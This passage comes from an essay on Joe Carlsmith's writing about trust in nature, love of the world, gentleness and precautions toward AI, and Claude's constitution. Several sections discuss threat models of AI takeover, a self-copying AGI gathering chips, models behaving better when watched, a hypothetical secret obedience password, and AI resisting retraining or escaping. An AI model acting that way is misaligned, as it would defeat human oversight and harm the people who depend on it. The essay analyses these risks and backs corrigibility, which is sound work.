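One of Carlsmith's readers objected that trust and distrust are social emotions, so anyone who feels them towards nature is treating nature as a person. On this view, deep atheism is closer to theism than ordinary atheism is, because the believer sees the universe as a friend and the deep atheist sees it as having let us down. A more thorough atheist would neither trust nor distrust nature.

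Carlsmith's definition of trust answers the objection that distrusting the world means attributing motives to it. A skater who doesn't trust the ice is predicting that it will crack, and she can predict this without thinking the ice has motives. Some of the language of deep atheism does personify the world, as when Carlsmith writes about orphans and a dead-eyed Nature, but he could drop that imagery and still make the same prediction.

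The definition doesn't answer the objection for love or forgiveness, because neither is a prediction. But some kinds of love don't need that answer. People love mountains, languages and pieces of music without supposing that these love them back, and Sagan's wonder at the stars is similar. A mother's love is harder to extend to the world, because a mother who stays with a difficult child is responding to someone who can notice that she stayed and may grow up differently because of it. This is also true of the world's people and animals, but not of its physical laws.

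Forgiveness is harder still, since it requires a wrongdoer. If nature is innocent, there is nothing to forgive it for. Near the end, though, Carlsmith asks readers to give other people the grace they would want for themselves, and adds, "And so, too, unto God." Since he doesn't believe the word refers to a person, he can't mean this literally. It makes better sense as a decision to stop resenting the world, which a person can do alone.

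In another comment, a reader compared Carlsmith's project to the efforts of Chinese rulers who likened themselves to gods and parents, with some success, to attract the devotion people feel towards both. The reader granted that Carlsmith's purpose is far kinder, but concluded that feelings can go wrong when people direct them at things unlike those the feelings developed for.

Separating love from trust also helps here. An emperor who passes for a father is dangerous mainly because his subjects believe he will look after them and therefore obey him. Carlsmith's kind of love involves neither that belief nor obedience. The universe does not give orders or collect taxes, though people who claim to speak for it sometimes do. Transferring family feeling is also not always a mistake. Adoptive parents love children they are not biologically related to, and much of morality consists of caring about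 strangers somewhat as we care about relatives.

Still, the comparison exposes a weakness in the passage from Chesterton. Patriotism is itself a family feeling that rulers have moved to a much larger object, and they have often used it to get young men killed. Chesterton's image of a flag over the family fortress is therefore poor evidence that such transfers are safe. To check a transfer, a person can ask what made the feeling appropriate in the first place and whether the new object has it too. Patience with a child makes sense partly because children develop. Patience with a society can make sense for a similar reason, but that reason doesn't apply to a virus.

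### Whether anyone ought to feel it

A third question came from the reader who raised the Chinese example. They leaned towards the neutral and negative parts of the spectrum, and Chesterton's passage did not make them feel loyal to the universe. They asked whether existential positive was just a fact about Carlsmith's psychology or something other people should feel too.

Much of the essay supports the modest reading. Carlsmith writes about how he relates to the world, and he doesn't mind if others dislike words like "holy" and "sacred". But he also says that he is more opinionated about these attitudes than about the forecasts, and his criticisms suggest that other people have missed something, as when he says that Lovecraft seems to be looking at a less beautiful world, or that the frisbee speaker has narrowed his attention. Similarly, someone who calls a sonata beautiful usually means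 more than that they enjoyed it, but can do little to persuade an unmoved listener except play it again.

Carlsmith's view of ethics limits what he can say to a reader who does not already love the world. A moral realist could say that reality deserves love whether or not anyone feels it. Carlsmith leans strongly towards anti-realism, so the most he can tell this reader is that they would come to love the world if they looked harder and reflected on what they already care about. That may be true of many people, but it need not be true of every reader.

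Nielsen gives a reason to doubt that argument would settle the matter in any case. He thinks everybody already has a stance towards the universe, formed by temperament, upbringing, emotion and experience, and that intellectual beliefs often contribute least. Albert Einstein reported that seeing a compass at age four gave him a powerful impression of a hidden order in the world. If Nielsen is right, Carlsmith had good reason to fill his essay with scenes from plays and films. They may change how a reader sees the world, as the compass did for Einstein, though being moved by a scene isn't evidence that the feeling is justified.

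Philosophers of religion have debated the question of justification. Yujin Nagasawa argues that the problem of evil is a problem for atheists as well as believers. Evolution seems to make suffering part of how nature works, which fits badly with what he calls existential optimism, the view that the world is good overall and that we should be thankful to exist. He thinks atheists are worse placed than theists to respond. Kahane, in *Optimism Without Theism?*, replies that even if atheism did rule out such optimism, this would be no threat to atheism. He also doubts that the suffering involved in evolution could by itself undermine optimism.

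Carlsmith's position avoids Nagasawa's problem by claiming less. A person can stay loyal to the world, or see it as innocent, without judging it good overall, so evidence that it isn't good doesn't prove them wrong. Prescott, in *The secular problem of evil*, poses a sharper dilemma for atheists and theists alike. He argues that people who meet their own basic interests are committed to a good-enough world, and that the actual world contains too much evil to be one. They must therefore either stay ignorant about the world or abandon those interests. Prior looks like a counterexample, since he has no illusions about the world and still asks for more life. A nurse on a ward where most of the patients will die can also see her surroundings clearly and keep looking after herself. Her commitment is to the patients and doesn't depend on believing the ward is good enough.

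So the love is possible, and the facts about suffering don't make it a mistake. But that doesn't yet give us a positive reason to love the world. The most obvious reason would be that the world contains a great deal of good. Carlsmith calls this the most basic rationale for existential positive, but he chooses not to rely on it because nobody yet knows how the good and the bad balance out. In Prior's last scene, he talks about loving the sunlight in the winter air and wanting to live until summer. His enjoyment of the sunlight is a reason to love it and his own life, whatever the rest of the universe is like. Someone whose life has been mostly pain may have no such reason.

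## Hope, and how to treat AI systems

Carlsmith leaves open whether the world's good outweighs its bad, and near the end of the essay, under the heading "Creating God", he finds room for hope in that uncertainty. By "God" he means the Real. Humans can't yet tell what reality as a whole is like, but they are part of it, so some small part of its character depends on them. If people make peace with one another, reality is peaceful at least here. "We are creating God as we go," Carlsmith writes. He thinks deep atheists tend to miss this when they talk as if humanity were fighting nature from the outside, because humans are part of nature.

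These premises are hard to deny, and they support a modest conclusion. A nurse who relieves a patient's pain reduces the amount of pain in the world, whatever is happening in other galaxies. She would still have that reason to do it if she learned that the universe is mostly bad.

The argument also supports hoping for something one doesn't expect, provided that it is possible and one cares about it. A man who has relapsed five times can hope to stay sober this year even if a statistician would predict another relapse. He also has a reason not to treat that forecast as settled, because the outcome depends partly on what he does. Carlsmith makes this point about humanity in general: "If we wish to learn that we were good, then let us choose goodness."

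The argument is less secure when it moves from one person to "we." The man can decide whether to pour himself a drink, but each of us can mostly only predict or influence what other people do. Hope for humanity therefore depends more on forecasts than hope for one's own conduct does.

The argument also doesn't show that reality as a whole will turn out well. Stalin was part of reality too, and a paperclip maximiser would be, so choices like theirs shape its character just as ours do. Our part may also be tiny, though Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that choices have effects that standard ideas of causation don't capture. Some decision theorists hold that if distant agents reason as you do, your choice is evidence about theirs, and you should choose with that in mind. This could make our part much larger, but it would magnify our bad decisions as well as our good ones, and nobody knows how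 many such agents exist.

### Gentleness with precautions

Carlsmith wants people to choose well about AI in particular, because much of what they are about to do has no precedent. They have bred dogs, but have never built a species smarter than themselves. They have taught children values, but have never used gradient descent to put values into minds that might be sentient. (Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its outputs score better.)

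The series applies the distinction between love and trust to AI systems, and recommends treating them gently while taking precautions against them. If people wait for proof of sentience before showing any care, they may be cruel to something that can suffer. But they would repeat Treadwell's mistake with the bears if they took signs of feeling as signs of good intentions.

A recent rule is one example of gentleness that is easy to practise. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's usage policy has barred "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models since 12 November 2026. The rule allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic enforces it with a feature, introduced in August 2025, that lets some models end a conversation as a last resort, except when a user seems at risk of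 harming themselves or others. In 2025, Anthropic researcher Kyle Fish put the chance that Claude was conscious at 15%. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV both reject the idea that AI could be conscious. Users can accept the rule without settling that dispute, because it places almost no burden on them.

Being gentle with AI systems is harder when a safety precaution might itself harm them. To find out whether a model is safe, a company may deceive it about its situation, then retrain it if it behaves badly. Companies can't simply stop deceiving models in tests, because a model that knows it is being watched may behave better than usual. But they can avoid tests that teach them little, and they can make some decisions reversible. For instance, Anthropic keeps the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models that have had significant use, so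 it could run a retired model again.

### Living with agents who want something else

Carlsmith offers the norms he calls niceness, liberalism and boundaries as an alternative to a contest for total control. Niceness means giving some weight to what others want, even when you don't share their aims. Liberal norms let people with different values live under common rules, and boundaries protect what belongs to each of them. Someone who loves paperclips can fill his garage with them without troubling anyone, but he becomes a threat if he melts down his neighbour's car for wire.

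By this standard, the paperclip maximiser is dangerous because it is ready to take everything, and some human moral theories share that fault. A utilitarian with unlimited power might notice that human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently and use their atoms for something better. Carlsmith therefore wants people to ask not only whether an agent's goals are good, but also how it treats those who disagree with it.

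Carlsmith gives no general formula for deciding when to be gentle and when to use force. He began the series with Abraham Lincoln's second inaugural address, which calls for both charity and firmness, because Lincoln was fighting a war while preparing for peace. Carlsmith acknowledges that this balance can frustrate readers who want to know what to do, and that he has left many of the hardest questions unaddressed.

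One of those questions is whether these norms can survive. Carlsmith praises their power as well as their virtue, and recent history offers some support, since liberal countries have often been richer and stronger than dictatorships. But the people who built those countries could not copy themselves. Rulers needed soldiers and workers who had their own aims and might desert or strike if treated badly enough. Large organisations also use a lot of resources to get their members to cooperate.

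AGI could remove these limits. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* doubts that friendship, democracy or liberalism would win a competition among such systems. An AGI that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself, which can then seek still more chips. If the copies share one goal, the AGI gains the economies of scale of a huge organisation without most of the internal conflict. It may then have no practical need to bargain with anyone smaller.

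### Whether good values can compete

Carlsmith took up this worry in a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*. He conceded that about a century of liberal success is a small sample for judging every possible political arrangement. He also expects AI to outcompete human workers at almost everything eventually, but doesn't think this alone would defeat human values. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard does work that the parents' values direct, and AI systems could do the same for people.

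In some competitions everyone loses. For example, two countries in an arms race may both prefer to have fewer weapons, and a reliable agreement would help them both. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about cases like this because better technology may make such agreements easier to keep.

Carlsmith is more worried about competition that puts good values at a disadvantage from the start. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is that agents with good values avoid this disadvantage because they can copy whatever works for their rivals. For example, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how it used them.

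Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning up a galaxy would let a traveller reach the next one 1% faster, the utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser would both think this a terrible waste and could agree not to do it. The locust would have no reason to join that agreement. Good agents may also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie or have fragile human bodies to protect.

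The usual remedy is to stop such agents from arising or becoming powerful, which might require limits on reproduction, military growth or the settlement of space. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A power strong enough to enforce these limits might become a tyranny or end growth and discovery. He also doubts that a locust world would necessarily be worthless, since its inhabitants would need great intelligence and might be conscious. He came to regret the word "locust" because it makes the agents sound like pests. He ended the talk with Louise Glück's poem "Witchgrass", which is written in the voice of a weed. Even so, he concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition.

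This conclusion brings back some of the yang that the series had tried to restrain. It can be compatible with liberalism, since liberal states already forbid private armies without telling citizens what to believe. But those laws deal mainly with conduct, and a ban on creating agents with certain values would require inspecting the agents' minds before they had done anything wrong.

The economies-of-scale objection is therefore a strong argument against predicting that liberal norms will win by themselves, but it doesn't show that the norms are bad. It also gives people a reason to act early, while power is still divided and even selfish parties have something to gain from agreements. Once one system or government no longer needs anyone else, only its own values will restrain it.

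### Choosing another mind's values

If so much depends on an AI system's values, its makers have a strong reason to shape them. C. S. Lewis feared "conditioners", people with enough scientific power to decide what later generations would care about. Carlsmith shares some of this fear, and he thinks current AI training would be unacceptable if companies did it to humans. But he also defends some deliberate steering of future values. Without it, an AI's values would come from whatever text and rewards its training happened to include, so the AI still wouldn't be free to choose for itself.

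Whether it is fair to compare AI training to brainwashing depends partly on when the training happens. Brainwashing overrides values a person already has, but a new model has no earlier values for its first training to override. The comparison is closer when a company retrains a model that has settled preferences and objects to the change. If that model is also sentient, Carlsmith's worry applies fully.

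In his later essays, Carlsmith argues that the makers of AI systems have less to get right. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, from November 2025, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with strange drives, and that a superintelligent system with such drives would take over and create a world worthless to humans. Carlsmith accepts that almost any flaw in an agent's long-term goals could be disastrous if the agent pursued them with enough power. But he thinks this is a reason not to build a "sovereign" AI, one that people would trust to run the universe without correction.

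Carlsmith would rather build AI systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. A person can refuse to steal without having a perfect plan for the economy, and an AI could have a similar aversion even if its inner workings were rather alien. Image classifiers make some mistakes no human would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use. This analogy is only partly reassuring, because a classifier's mistakes rarely give it a chance to seize power. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives in AI systems smarter than humans, and he wants any such period to be brief.

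In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), he again rejects the idea that AI systems must be fit to become "dictators-of-the-universe". He argues that people need to take the next few steps well without knowing where the whole path leads. Still, some concepts need more precision than others. A superintelligent adviser could influence people by methods they don't understand, and would have to judge which of these methods counted as manipulation. If it extended the concept in a way its users would reject on reflection, they might never notice. So a system can be safe without sharing all human values, but it may need a very human understanding of a few of them.

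### Claude's constitution

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on *Claude's Constitution*, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic published the document in January 2026 and uses it in training. Amanda Askell wrote most of it. Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections and had a central role in revising the text, and LawAI, a legal research institute, calls him one of the document's principal authors.

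Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgment than on strict rules, much as the essay leaves the choice between yin and yang to be made case by case. Carlsmith explained the constitution's approach in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026. He said that philosophers who try to turn moral common sense into a system often end up with something worse, and that current models already understand much of common sense. He also distinguished an AI that obeys whatever its constitution says from one that has taken its constitution's values as its own. The first kind might accept an amendment telling it to commit murder. Anthropic aims for the second kind, which could resist a wicked amendment but might also keep a mistaken value.

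Relying on judgment has a drawback, as Carlsmith acknowledged, because outsiders can't always tell from the constitution's text what Claude will do. Precedents might make its behavior easier to predict. According to Marginal Revolution's *My recent visit to Anthropic* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen attended a two-day session on rewriting the constitution and advised the company to borrow more from case law.

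The constitution's approach to human oversight is closer to the essay's mistrust of bare intelligence than to its liberalism. It asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down, because training may have given it flawed values. Claude may refuse a task it finds wrong and explain why, but it may not sabotage its retraining or try to escape. Two citizens with equal rights wouldn't accept this arrangement, because one party can rewrite the other's values. It makes more sense as a temporary precaution while nobody can reliably check what a model values. Carlsmith pointed out at Yale that even a right to refuse could become a great power. If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, they could halt it by refusing together.

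Evidence from 2026 supports the precaution. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents and an October report on unintended actions Claude took during the company's evaluations and internal use.

The constitution also tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. This addresses Carlsmith's fear, expressed in the series, of people who seek total control for good purposes, but Anthropic wrote the rule and trains the model that is supposed to follow it. Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that the document gives final authority to the company's own "legitimate decision-making processes". LawAI adds that no democratic process produced it and that no independent body settles disputes about its meaning.

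Carlsmith made similar criticisms at Yale, where he was speaking for himself. He wanted companies to publish their constitutions and any changes to them, so that the public could protest if a company removed such a rule. He admitted that publication would not expose a secret password that made a model obey one executive. He called the current way of making these decisions "not remotely acceptable", but he didn't want a government to have sole control either, since he thinks so much power isn't safe in any one place.

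eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* quotes the constitution's description of Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain". Anthropic uses the constitution to explain its reasons to Claude at length, hoping Claude will come to agree with them. This is more respectful than bare commands, and it fits the gentleness of the series. But Claude's agreement would be weak evidence that the treatment is fair, because Anthropic trained Claude on the same document.
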